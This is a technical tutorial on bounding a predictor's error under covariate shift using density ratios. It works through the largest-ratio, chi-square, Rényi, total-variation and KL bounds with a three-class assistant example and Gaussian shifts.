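# Bounding a predictor's error on new queries with density ratios

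## Average excess loss, shifted queries and the density ratio

Density-ratio bounds are inequalities from statistical learning theory that use a predictor's average error over one population of queries to limit its average error over another. They are needed because people rarely use a model on the same mix of inputs that they trained it on. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, give some examples. Lenders fit credit models to the customers they approved and then apply them to people they rejected. Medical images vary from hospital to hospital with the equipment and the protocol. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, add an example from image recognition, where the Internet pictures used for training have a different distribution from those in CIFAR-10, a standard set of test images.

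Introductory theory mostly leaves out shifted queries. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and remarks in passing that this is never true in practice. When the distributions differ, a small average error is weaker evidence than it looks. A predictor can have a low average error because it does well on common queries, even if it does badly on rare ones, and the problem may go unnoticed until the rare queries become common.

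### Predictors, targets and excess loss

A predictor is a function that returns an answer, here usually a number or a probability, to every query. A query, written x, is one input to the predictor, such as a loan application, a scan, or a question typed into a chatbot. The training query distribution π describes how much weight each query gets in the average loss that training reduces. The deployment query distribution λ describes how often each query appears in use. The letters π and λ follow *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proposes an AI system that estimates probabilities and has no stake in the effects of its estimates.

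To measure how wrong an answer is, we need an ideal answer to compare it with. Bach defines one by fixing the query x. The outcome y is still uncertain, since two applicants with identical forms may behave differently, but each possible answer has an expected loss at x. The answer with the smallest expected loss is the ideal one, called the target. The answer at one query doesn't constrain the answer at another, so the best predictor overall gives the target at every query. The target may be the true conditional mean or probability. In the 2026 proposal, it is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed prior and a fixed body of data.

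The per-query excess loss ℓ(x) is the expected loss of the predictor's answer on x minus the expected loss of the target's answer on x. Its form depends on the loss function, and most of what follows uses one of two forms.

For squared loss, the expected loss of an answer z splits into the variance of y at that query plus the squared distance from z to the true mean. Nobody can do anything about the variance. The target pays it too, so it cancels, and

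ℓ(x) = (predictor's answer − true mean)².

If 30% of applicants with a certain form will default and the predictor gives a probability of 50%, its expected squared loss is 0.25. Of this, 0.21 is unavoidable variance, and the remaining 0.04 is the excess loss ℓ(x).

Log loss charges the predictor minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. Write p\* for the target's probabilities and p for the predictor's. The subtraction leaves

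ℓ(x) = Σ p\*(y|x) · log [ p\*(y|x) / p(y|x) ], summed over the possible outcomes y.

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target's answer to the predictor's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Feng and Tian (2024) stress in *Lecture 3* that this holds at every x, not just on average. For the loan applicant above, the divergence is 0.082 with natural logarithms.

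The two losses differ sharply on confident mistakes. If the predictor gives that same applicant a default probability of 0.1%, the squared excess about doubles, to 0.089, while the log excess grows about eighteenfold, to 1.46. For probabilities, the squared excess is at most 1, but the log excess grows without limit as the predictor's probability for an outcome that can happen goes to zero.

The average excess loss ε is the mean of ℓ(x) when x comes from π:

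ε = Σ π(x) · ℓ(x).

(For continuous queries an integral replaces the sum, and densities replace probabilities.)

### The density ratio

The density ratio w(x) = λ(x)/π(x) is how many times as often a query x occurs in deployment as in training. The running example is a made-up assistant whose queries fall into three classes, in proportions that differ between training and deployment.

| Class of query | Share of training (π) | Share of deployment (λ) | Density ratio (w) |
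|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Technical | 9.9% | 30% | 3.03 |
| Hazard-related | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |

The ratio is 200 even though everyday queries are still the largest class in deployment. It is this large almost entirely because hazard-related queries made up only 0.1% of training. If they had made up 10%, the same 20% share in deployment would give a ratio of 2.

The average of w over the training distribution π is always 1 (here 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), because λ sums to 1, so the ratio cannot be large everywhere. Its spread varies between shifts. The usual measure of spread is the chi-square divergence χ², which is the variance of w under π, so the mean of w² is 1 + χ². In the example that mean is 41.2, and the hazard class contributes 40 of it.

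The table gives one ratio for each class, which is the average, weighted by training frequency, of the ratios of the queries in it. Suppose that half of the hazard-related training queries concern chemistry, and that chemistry makes up 19 of the class's 20 percentage points in deployment. The ratio is then 380 for hazardous chemistry and 20 for the other hazards, while the ratio for the whole class is still 200. Dividing classes more finely can raise the largest ratio or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, so a coarse grouping gives only a lower bound on the largest ratio.

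The ratio matters because of an identity. Since λ(x) = π(x) · w(x) wherever π(x) is above zero,

Σ λ(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ π(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x).

The average excess loss in deployment is thus the training average of the same losses, each multiplied by its density ratio. If the excess losses are 0.01 on everyday queries, 0.02 on technical ones and 0.5 on hazard-related ones, the average under π is about 0.0115, and the hazard class contributes less than a twentieth of it. Under λ the three contributions are 0.005, 0.006 and 0.1, for an average of 0.111. This is nearly ten times the average under π, for the same predictor.

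The calculation requires ℓ for each class. Someone who knows only ε must instead use inequalities that combine ε with a summary of w, such as its largest value or χ².

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is an early statistics paper that takes this approach. Covariate shift is a change in how often queries occur while the correct answer to each stays the same. Shimodaira measured error by expected KL loss and used the same identity, familiar from importance sampling, to decide how heavily to weight each training example.

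### Three conditions for carrying an average over

The step from ε to a statement about deployment rests on three conditions:

1. The correct answer to each query is the same in training and in deployment.
2. Every query that can occur in deployment had some probability in training.
3. The per-query excess loss ℓ(x) is never negative.

**Unchanged answers.** Feng and Tian's derivation of the identity relies on the assumption that the answers have not changed. It starts with the ratio of the joint probabilities of query and outcome, which is the product of the query ratio, w(x), and a ratio for the outcome given the query. If the answers have not changed, the second ratio equals 1 and only w(x) remains. If a recession doubles the default rate among applicants with identical forms, the second ratio no longer equals 1, and a predictor with an ε of zero can be badly wrong even on queries that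 were very common in training.

What must stay the same across the two distributions depends on the loss. Lee and Ma require only the conditional mean of the outcome to match, while the classical condition requires the whole conditional distribution to match. Matching means are enough for squared loss, because ℓ(x) depends on the outcome only through its mean. Log loss generally needs the classical condition, because KL divergence involves every outcome's probability, though the two conditions are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes. When the target is a posterior, the condition is easy to meet, since the prior and data are fixed before any query. But ℓ(x) then measures distance from the posterior, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that the posterior may itself be mistaken.

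If π(x) is zero, ℓ(x) has no effect on ε. If the hazard-related queries were removed from the example's training mix, the predictor's answers to them could be perfect or absurd without changing ε, even though those queries would still make up a fifth of deployment. The density ratio would be infinite for those queries. The condition that rules this out is absolute continuity of λ with respect to π, which means that any set of queries with zero probability under π must also have zero probability under λ. Lee and Ma assume that the ratio is finite everywhere, and Feng and Tian describe the infinite case as "not fixable in general".

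This condition is weak, so meeting it offers little reassurance. One hazard-related query in a billion would satisfy it, even though the density ratio would be 200 million.

**No negative excess.** This condition holds automatically when ℓ(x) compares the predictor with the best possible answer at each query. But much of learning theory measures excess loss against the best predictor in a limited class, such as all linear functions or all networks of a given size. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) defines regret this way and explicitly allows for a class that lacks the pointwise best answers. The best predictor in such a class may do poorly on some queries in order to do better on others, so another predictor can have negative excess loss on the queries where it does poorly.

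Multiplying a predictor's average excess error on training queries by a number does not, in general, bound its excess error on new queries. Suppose the training queries are yes-or-no questions in two equal halves, where the right answer is "yes" 75% of the time in the first half and "no" 75% of the time in the second. The class contains two predictors, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". Each is wrong on half of all training queries, so they tie for best. The excess error of "always no" relative to "always yes" is +0.5 on the first half and −0.5 on the second, so it averages zero. If users then ask only questions from the first half, "always no" is wrong 75% of the time and "always yes" 25%, so the excess error is 0.5. The largest density ratio in this shift is only 2, but multiplying the training average by 2, or by any other number, still gives zero.

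The problem disappears when the target is the benchmark. The target answers "yes" on the first half and "no" on the second, and is wrong 25% of the time on both. Against the target, "always no" has an excess of 0.5 on the first half and 0 on the second, so ε is 0.25. When only the first half is asked, the excess is 0.5, which is 2 × 0.25. The earlier average was zero because positive and negative excesses cancelled, which can't happen here because neither half has a negative excess.

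Another difficulty with a limited class is that its best member depends on the distribution. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with squared loss. One source always produces 0.1, another produces 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the class contains only the predictions 0.3 and 0.6. On the constant source 0.3 is better, with a loss of 0.04 against 0.25. On the random source 0.6 is slightly better, with a loss of 0.26 against 0.29. A predictor that answers 0.6 therefore has zero regret on the random source and a regret of 0.21 on the constant one, partly because the benchmark is different.

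Lee and Ma also define excess risk against the best predictor in a class, but for their main results they assume that the class contains the true regression function, which makes the two benchmarks the same. (The section on reweighted data covers how a limited class affects training.) If the target is a posterior, the expected losses in ℓ(x) must be taken over outcomes drawn from that posterior. If they were taken over real outcomes, another predictor could beat a mistaken posterior, and ℓ(x) would again be negative.

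### The population average and the measured loss

ε is an average over the whole distribution π. It is not the number on a training curve, and there are three separate reasons why the two differ.

The measured loss includes the target's own loss. In the loan example, the predictor's squared loss was 0.25, but its excess loss was only 0.04. Calculating the excess loss from the measured loss requires knowing the variance, which is usually unknown in real problems.

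A predictor also fits chance features of its training examples. Bach illustrates this with polynomials fitted to 20 noisy points from a quadratic curve. A polynomial of degree 2 has an error of 0.04 on those points and 0.07 on test data. With degree 15, the training error falls to 0.01, but the test error is above 14,500.

Fresh data from π solve the overfitting problem, but a finite sample may still miss the queries that matter most after a shift. In the three-class example, a test set of 1,000 queries contains one hazard-related query on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the measured loss doesn't include any error on a class that will make up a fifth of the queries in deployment. Even 10,000 queries would yield only about ten from that class.

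The bounds assume that ε is known, or at least safely below some known value, and cover only the step from π to λ. Anyone who applies them to a real system must first estimate ε from the sample by ordinary statistical methods, and any error in that estimate carries over into the bound.

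## The bounds and the exact worst case

Since ε doesn't show which queries the errors fall on, a bound has to hold for every possible arrangement of them. Write E_π[·] for an average over queries drawn from π and E_λ[·] for an average over queries drawn from λ. The identity from the previous section becomes

E_λ[ℓ] = E_π[w·ℓ], where E_π[ℓ] = ε.

The task is to limit E_π[w·ℓ] using ε, some summary of w, and sometimes a ceiling L on the loss at any single query.

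Statisticians and information theorists call such results change-of-measure inequalities and proved many of them for other purposes. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, mostly use them to study overfitting. They compare the joint distribution of a training set and the model trained on it with the distribution in which the two are independent. The inequalities hold for any pair of distributions that meets their conditions, so they apply to π and λ without change.

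### The largest-ratio bound

Let W be the largest value of the density ratio. Since ℓ is never negative, replacing w(x) with W at every query can only raise the average:

E_λ[ℓ] = E_π[w·ℓ] ≤ W · E_π[ℓ] = W·ε.

In the three-class example W is 200, so an ε of 0.0001 guarantees a deployment average of at most 0.02.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, use W in this way for experimental design, where an algorithm selects the training inputs predicted to be most informative. Those inputs are rarely typical of the ones the model is later used on. Their bound on test error is W times the sum of three terms: the squared gap between the truth and the best model in the class, a term that shrinks as the sample grows, and a correction for the interaction between these two kinds of error.

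The largest-ratio bound holds even if the loss has no ceiling, and in that case no smaller bound is valid. Suppose the assistant in the example is perfect on everyday and technical queries but has an excess log loss of 10 on every hazard-related one, which would require giving a probability of about 0.005% to something that is certain to happen. Then ε is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and the deployment average is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which equals the bound of 200 × 0.01 = 2. If the loss cannot exceed 1, a bound of 2 is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

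W's drawback is that a tiny group of queries can determine it. Suppose the example had a fourth class that made up one query in a billion in training and one in a million in deployment. Its ratio would be 1,000, so W would rise from 200 to 1,000 and the bound would become five times as large. Yet with losses of at most 1, failing on every query in that class would add at most a millionth to the average deployment loss.

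### The chi-square bound

The chi-square divergence uses the whole distribution of w and gives little weight to groups that are rare in deployment too. The proof rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

E_λ[ℓ] = E_π[w·ℓ] ≤ √( E_π[w²] · E_π[ℓ²] ) = √( (1 + χ²) · E_π[ℓ²] ).

*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) lists this as a known result. The one-in-a-billion class adds only about 0.001 to χ², because its squared density ratio is a million and its weight is one billionth.

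In return, the bound requires the second moment of the loss, E_π[ℓ²], which ε doesn't determine. For example, two predictors can both have an ε of 0.001 but have different second moments. One has a loss of 0.001 on every query, so its second moment is 0.000001 and the bound is 0.0064. The other has a loss of 1 on hazard-related queries and 0 on all others, so its second moment is 0.001 and the bound is 0.203. Their true average losses in deployment are 0.001 and 0.2, respectively.

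No formula that uses only ε and χ² could replace the second moment when losses have no ceiling. If all of the excess loss falls in the one-in-a-billion class, the deployment average is 1,000ε, although the class barely changes χ². More generally, a class with ratio r and training probability 1/r³ adds about 1/r to χ² but can multiply ε by r. As r grows, the class's contribution to χ² goes to zero while the possible deployment loss grows without limit.

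With a ceiling L, the second moment is easy to control. Since ℓ² ≤ L·ℓ at every query, E_π[ℓ²] is at most Lε, and

E_λ[ℓ] ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · L·ε ).

This formula is wasteful when the shift is small. If training and deployment are identical, χ² is zero and the deployment average is exactly ε, but with L = 1 and ε = 0.01 the formula still gives 0.1. Centring removes the waste. Because w averages 1 under π and ℓ averages ε,

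E_π[w·ℓ] = ε + E_π[ (w − 1)(ℓ − ε) ].

Cauchy–Schwarz applied to the last term gives at most √(χ² · variance of ℓ). The variance is E_π[ℓ²] − ε², which is at most Lε − ε². Hence

E_λ[ℓ] ≤ ε + √( χ² · ε(L − ε) ).

Liu and colleagues derive the version of this bound for events, in which the loss is 1 on a set of queries A and 0 elsewhere. Their main tool is the data-processing inequality, which states that discarding information about the queries cannot increase a divergence such as χ². They discard everything except whether the query is in A. What remains is a comparison of two coin flips, one with probability π(A) and one with probability λ(A), so

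(λ(A) − π(A))² / ( π(A)(1 − π(A)) ) ≤ χ².

Solving for λ(A) gives the centred bound with ε = π(A) and L = 1. They conjecture that the inequality may already be optimal. A simple shift shows that, when the bound is below 1, no smaller bound can follow from π(A) and χ² alone. This shift raises the frequency of every query in A by one factor and lowers the frequency of all others by another. The ratio then takes only two values, so keeping only whether a query is in A loses nothing, and the inequality becomes an equality.

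Any bound for events also applies to losses between 0 and L, though the argument for this is not from any of the papers named here. If we flag each query at random with probability ℓ(x)/L, the flagged share is ε/L in training and E_λ[ℓ]/L in deployment. The chance of a flag depends only on the query, so flagging doesn't change the density ratio, and the event bound applies directly to the flags.

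### The square root of ε

Reducing the training error ε shrinks the chi-square bound proportionally less than the largest-ratio bound. Cutting ε tenfold cuts the largest-ratio bound, Wε, tenfold, but it cuts the chi-square bound, √((1 + χ²)Lε), by a factor of only about 3.2.

The square root arises because a fixed χ² allows higher ratios on rarer sets of queries. A set A with training probability π(A) and an average ratio r contributes at least π(A)·r² to the mean of w². That mean is 1 + χ², so r can be at most √((1 + χ²)/π(A)). With a smaller ε, a predictor can fail only on a smaller set, but χ² allows a larger ratio there. In the example with L = 1, this limit is about 203 on a set with training probability 0.001 and 642 on one with probability 0.0001. The true ratio never exceeds 200, so χ² alone gives a poor bound for very small ε.

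For the average distance from the target, as opposed to the average loss, the square root costs nothing. The following bound is a direct use of Cauchy–Schwarz and not a result from the papers named here. Let d(x) be the absolute difference between the predictor's answer and the target at x. Under squared loss ℓ = d², so

E_λ[d] = E_π[w·d] ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · E_π[d²] ) = √( (1 + χ²) · ε ).

The second moment of d is ε, so the bound needs no ceiling. For log loss and yes-or-no outcomes, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two probabilities using their KL divergence, gives d² ≤ ℓ/2, and the bound becomes √((1 + χ²)ε/2).

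The largest ratio W also bounds the average distance, because a mean is at most the root mean square: E_λ[d] ≤ √(E_λ[d²]) ≤ √(Wε). This bound is never tighter than the chi-square bound, because 1 + χ² is the mean of w² under π, which equals the mean of w under λ and so cannot exceed W. With ε = 0.0001 under squared loss, the three-class example gives 0.064 from χ² and 0.141 from W. A predictor whose distance from the target is proportional to w reaches 0.064, with errors of 0.31 on hazard-related queries, 0.005 on technical ones and 0.001 on everyday ones.

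### The Hölder and Rényi family

Hölder's inequality generalises Cauchy–Schwarz and connects the two bounds. It replaces the two squares with any pair of powers α and β greater than 1 such that 1/α + 1/β = 1. Applied to w and ℓ, it gives

E_λ[ℓ] ≤ ( E_π[w^α] )^(1/α) · ( E_π[ℓ^β] )^(1/β), with β = α/(α − 1).

A bound that uses a higher moment of the ratio can use a lower moment of the loss. When α = 2, both powers are 2. When α = 4, the loss's power β is 4/3, and as α grows, β approaches 1, where ε alone is enough. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* extends the chi-square bound to general α in this way, using a divergence that rescales E_π[w^α].

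Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, add the ceiling L. They wanted to combine predictors trained on several kinds of text, such as reviews of films and of books, and then apply the combination to another kind. Define

d_α = ( E_π[w^α] )^(1/(α − 1)).

The logarithm of d_α is the Rényi divergence of order α. Since ℓ^β ≤ L^(β − 1) · ℓ, Hölder's inequality becomes

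E_λ[ℓ] ≤ ( d_α · ε )^((α − 1)/α) · L^(1/α).

At order 2, the coverage coefficient d_α is 1 + χ², which gives the uncentred chi-square bound. As the order goes to infinity, d_α approaches W and the bound approaches the largest-ratio bound. Over this range, the power of ε rises from one half to one and d_α grows.

The best order depends on ε. In the three-class example with L = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.064 at order 2, 0.036 at order 4 and 0.025 at order 10, and it approaches 0.02 as the order grows. With ε = 0.01, order 2 beats order 4, with a bound of 0.64 against a vacuous 1.12. Order 1.5 is near the best choice and gives 0.52.

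Mansour and colleagues also prove that the family is nearly tight when only ε and d_α are known. They take a predictor with error rate ε and construct a deployment distribution that raises the frequency of every query it gets wrong by the same factor and lowers the frequency of the rest. The resulting error rate is almost as high as the bound, and would be about 99% of it at order 2 with the example's χ² of 40.2. Improving on the family therefore requires more information about w than a single d_α.

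For events, the inequality also works in the opposite direction. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) uses it to show that an event with a substantial probability under one distribution must have a certain minimum probability under another. In the notation used here,

π(A) ≥ λ(A)^(α/(α − 1)) / d_α,

and at infinite order π(A) ≥ λ(A)/W. Suppose the assistant fails outright on 10% of deployment queries. Order 2 implies that it fails on at least 0.024% of training queries, while infinite order implies at least 0.05%. A tester who draws 10,000 fresh queries from π should then find at least five failures on average, which is reassuring only if the tester can recognise a failure.

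*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) gives the same Hölder proof in logarithmic form and credits the inequality to Bégin and colleagues. That version keeps the moment of the loss as it is, so it doesn't need a ceiling on the loss.

### Additive bounds

The total-variation bound adds a penalty to ε, where the earlier bounds multiply it. The total variation distance TV is the sum of λ(x) − π(x) over all queries that are more frequent in deployment than in training. Those queries are the only ones that can push the average up, and each unit of extra frequency can add at most L. Therefore

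E_λ[ℓ] ≤ ε + L·TV.

In the three-class example, technical queries gain 0.201 in probability and hazard-related ones gain 0.199, so TV is 0.4. The bound therefore stays above 0.4 however small ε becomes. This makes it of little use for a very accurate predictor, but it still holds when deployment includes queries that never occur in training. If the developers removed every hazard-related query from training, W and χ² would become infinite, while TV would rise only from 0.400 to 0.401.

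A threshold γ on the density ratio combines multiplication and addition. Split w into the part up to γ and the excess above it, written (w − γ)₊, which is w − γ where that is positive and 0 elsewhere. The part up to γ contributes at most γε. The excess contributes at most L times its own average, so for every γ ≥ 0

E_λ[ℓ] ≤ γ·ε + L · E_π[ (w − γ)₊ ].

Liu and colleagues prove this for events. The average excess on the right is called the hockey-stick divergence, after the shape of (w − γ)₊. Setting γ = 1 gives the total-variation bound, and setting γ = W gives the largest-ratio bound because no density ratio exceeds W.

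*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a looser version that is easier to estimate. It gives up entirely on queries whose ratio exceeds γ and charges the full L for each of them:

E_λ[ℓ] ≤ γ·ε + L · λ(w > γ).

As Liu and colleagues point out, this version depends on how often the ratio exceeds γ but not on how far. This loosens the bound by L·γ·π(w > γ). The main advantage of this version is that a developer can estimate λ(w > γ) as the share of deployment queries with a ratio above γ, without knowing the ratios accurately.

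### The exact worst case

All of these bounds summarise the density ratio w by one or two numbers. Someone who knows the whole ratio, along with ε and L, can calculate the largest possible deployment loss exactly. The derivation below uses standard techniques but does not come from any of the papers named in this section.

Suppose an adversary decides where the predictor makes its errors. She can choose any loss ℓ(x) between 0 and L, as long as its average under π is ε, and she wants to maximize its average under λ, the deployment loss. Raising the loss at a query x uses up her budget ε in proportion to π(x) and adds to the deployment loss in proportion to λ(x). Each unit of budget used at x therefore adds λ(x)/π(x), the density ratio, to the deployment loss.

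Her best plan is to start with the highest-ratio queries and set their loss to L, then move on to those with the next highest ratio, until the budget runs out. At that point the set A of queries with loss L has training probability ε/L. If the budget runs out partway through a group of queries with equal ratios, it makes no difference which of them she picks. The deployment average is

worst case = L·λ(A) = ε · (mean of w over A),

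where the mean weights queries by their training frequency.

To see that no other plan does better, let γ be the ratio at which her budget runs out, let ℓ\* be her plan, and let ℓ be any other allowed plan. Where w is above γ, ℓ\* is at its maximum L, so ℓ\* − ℓ is zero or positive. Where w is below γ, ℓ\* is zero, so ℓ\* − ℓ is zero or negative. The product (w − γ)(ℓ\* − ℓ) is thus never negative at any query. Averaging it under π gives

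E_π[w·ℓ\*] − E_π[w·ℓ] ≥ γ·(ε − ε) = 0.

The same reasoning proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. It also solves the fractional knapsack problem, where a packer fills a bag up to a weight limit with divisible goods, taking the most valuable per kilogram first.

The worst case also equals the threshold bound from the previous subsection at the best choice of γ, which is the ratio where the adversary's budget runs out. Both steps of that bound's proof then hold with equality. The adversary places losses only on queries with ratios of at least γ, so the part of w up to γ contributes exactly γε. Every query with a ratio above γ has loss L, so the part above γ contributes exactly L · E_π[(w − γ)₊].

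It follows that the other bounds are relaxations of the exact value. The largest-ratio and total-variation bounds use a fixed γ, which may not be the best one, and the version in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* enlarges the excess term. The chi-square bound takes one more step. The square of the mean ratio over A is at most the mean of w² over A, and this is at most (1 + χ²)/π(A), because A cannot contribute more to the overall mean of w² than the whole distribution does. With π(A) = ε/L, the worst case is at most

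ε · √( (1 + χ²)·L/ε ) = √( (1 + χ²)·L·ε ).

The step loses little if and only if w is roughly constant on A and most of the mean of w² comes from queries in A.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) fixes the losses and lets an adversary choose the deployment distribution, with the density ratio capped at 1/α, where α is a fraction of the training population, not a Rényi order. The adversary spreads deployment over the fraction α of training queries with the highest losses. The resulting deployment loss is the mean loss on those queries, which is called the conditional value at risk in finance. The exact worst case above instead fixes the ratios and lets the adversary choose the losses, so the multiplier on ε is the conditional value at risk of w.

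Knowing the per-class losses gives a much tighter bound in the mirror problem, where the deployment mix is unknown except that no ratio exceeds 200. The previous section gave the assistant losses of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5 on its three classes, for an ε of about 0.0115. The 0.5% of training queries with the highest losses then consists of all the hazard-related queries and some technical ones. Their mean loss is 0.116, so the mean loss under any permitted mix is at most 0.116. The largest-ratio bound, which uses ε instead of the per-class losses, gives 2.3.

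### The three-class example

The table compares the bounds for losses between 0 and 1, using the example's W of 200, χ² of about 40.2 and TV of 0.4. The chi-square row uses the centred formula. The truncation row uses the bound that assumes a loss of L everywhere above γ, with the γ that makes it tightest.

| Bound on deployment loss | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 (vacuous) |
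| Chi-square | 0.063 | 0.201 | 0.64 |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.401 | 0.41 |
| Truncation | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.230 |
| Exact worst case | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.227 |

At ε = 0.0001, the adversary can fail on only a tenth of the hazard-related queries. These queries all have a ratio of 200, so the largest-ratio bound is exact, and the chi-square bound is about three times too high.

At ε = 0.001, the predictor can fail on the whole hazard class and nothing else. The chi-square bound is now almost exact as well, because that class contributes 40 of the 41.2 in the mean of w². The ratio is nearly two-valued, and in the two-valued case Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality.

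At ε = 0.01, the hazard class is too small to contain all the errors. Errors there use 0.001 of the budget and produce a deployment loss of 0.2. The remaining 0.009 goes to technical queries, where the ratio is 3.03, and adds only 0.027, for an exact worst case of 0.227. The largest-ratio bound multiplies the whole budget by 200, so it exceeds 1. The total variation bound is tighter than the chi-square bound here, but the truncation bound with γ = 3.03 is within 0.003 of the exact value.

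The largest-ratio bound becomes vacuous once ε reaches L/W, which is 0.005 in the example. The uncentred chi-square bound becomes vacuous once ε reaches L/(1 + χ²), about 0.024. The largest-ratio bound is the smaller of the two until ε reaches (1 + χ²)·L/W², about 0.001, and the chi-square bound is smaller beyond that.

These figures are based on a single ratio for all hazard-related queries. If we use the previous section's finer division, with ratios of 380 for hazardous chemistry and 20 for other hazards, W rises to 380 and χ² to about 72.6. For ε = 0.0001, the exact worst case rises from 0.02 to 0.038, since the adversary can put every error into chemistry. For ε = 0.001, it stays at 0.2, because she can already fail on both chemistry and the other hazards, but the largest-ratio bound rises to 0.38 and the chi-square bound to 0.27. A finer division can therefore loosen both bounds even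 when the exact worst case stays the same.

A real predictor's errors need not be distributed as badly as in the exact worst case. With the per-class losses from the previous section, the deployment average was 0.111, while the exact worst case for the same ε is 0.232, about twice as high. Narrowing that gap requires facts about the predictor's errors as well as about w. Some of these facts appear in "Models that transfer better than the bounds say".

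### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

The KL divergence from λ to π is the average of the logarithm of w over deployment queries:

KL = E_λ[ ln w ].

The KL divergence is the limit of the Rényi divergence as the order α falls to 1, but the Hölder bound is uninformative in that limit because the exponent of ε, (α − 1)/α, goes to zero and the bound rises to L. A useful KL bound therefore needs a separate proof.

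Start again by keeping only the fact of whether a query is in a set A. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two resulting coin flips is at most the full KL:

λ(A)·ln( λ(A)/π(A) ) + (1 − λ(A))·ln( (1 − λ(A))/(1 − π(A)) ) ≤ KL.

On the left, the terms that involve only λ(A) add up to minus the entropy of a coin flip, which is never below −ln 2. The term with 1 − π(A) is not negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. This leaves λ(A)·ln(1/π(A)) − ln 2 ≤ KL, or

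λ(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln( 1/π(A) ).

Liu and colleagues credit this form to Bassily and colleagues and also give a sharper one.

Suppose KL is 3 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) and A has a training probability of 0.0001. The numerator is 3.69, the denominator is 9.21, and the bound is about 0.4. A set of queries that made up one in ten thousand during training could therefore make up two fifths of deployment without violating the KL limit. Raising the frequency of A to 0.399 and scaling everything else down evenly gives a KL of almost exactly 3 nats, so the bound is not this large because of the crude steps in the proof. The density ratio on A is then almost 4,000, and χ² is about 1,590.

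A KL limit allows such a shift because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, not the ratio itself. A set with a deployment share of 0.4 and a ratio of 4,000 contributes 0.4 × 8.3 = 3.3 to the average of ln w under λ, and the rest of the distribution brings the total down to 3. The same set contributes 0.4 × 4,000 = 1,600 to the average of w under λ, which equals 1 + χ². The logarithm also makes the KL bound fall slowly as A becomes rarer in training. Reducing A's training probability from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million would lower the bound only from 0.4 to 0.2.

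The order of the divergence matters a great deal when the limit is the same number of nats. For a set with training probability 0.0001 and a limit of 3 nats, the comparison is as follows:

| Divergence limited to 3 nats | Summary of w | Largest deployment share allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| KL (order 1) | average of ln w under λ is 3 | 0.40 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1 + χ² is 20.1 | 0.045 |
| Rényi, infinite order | W is 20.1 | 0.002 |

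For moderate values of ε, though, the KL bound can be tighter than the chi-square bound. In the three-class example KL is only 1.1 nats, since the logarithm of 200 is 5.3. With L = 1, the KL bounds for ε = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 are 0.19, 0.26 and 0.39. At ε = 0.01 the chi-square bound is 0.64, well above the KL bound. As ε shrinks the order reverses, because the KL bound falls only as 1/ln(1/ε), while the chi-square bound falls as √ε and the largest-ratio bound as ε.

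## Gaussian queries and long texts

In the running example, the density ratio takes only three values, one for each class. When a query has many features, such as the measurements in a medical record or the words in a text, small shifts in each feature can combine into very large ratios. Gaussian (bell-curve) queries have exact formulas for their coverage coefficients, which show how quickly this happens.

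### Moving the mean

Suppose a query is a list of numbers, and that under π they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. In deployment the variances stay the same, but the means move to m = (m₁, m₂, …). Dividing one density by the other gives

w(x) = exp( m·x − ‖m‖²/2 ),

where m·x is the sum of the products mᵢxᵢ and ‖m‖² is the sum of the squares mᵢ². This ratio grows without limit in the direction of the shift, so W is infinite and the largest-ratio bound gives no guarantee.

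The mean of w² is still finite. It equals the mean of w under λ, and a query from λ is m plus a standard Gaussian z, so

1 + χ² = E[ exp( ‖m‖²/2 + m·z ) ] = exp(‖m‖²/2) · exp(‖m‖²/2) = exp(‖m‖²).

*Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) gives a more general formula, which covers this case and the change of variance below.

If each of 100 coordinates moves by 0.3, ‖m‖² is 9 and 1 + χ² is about 8,100. Given equal numbers of training and deployment queries, the best guess about where a query came from would be right only 56% of the time using one coordinate, but 93% of the time using all 100.

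The table shows the previous section's bounds for this shift, with losses between 0 and 1. The Hölder column uses the best order for each ε.

| ε | Chi-square bound | Best Hölder bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.040 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 8.97 (vacuous) | 0.999 | 0.75 |

In the exact worst case, the predictor fails on the queries that lie furthest along the direction of m. Along that direction, the training and deployment queries follow bell curves whose means are three standard deviations apart. A predictor that fails on one training query in ten thousand can therefore fail on almost a quarter of deployment queries.

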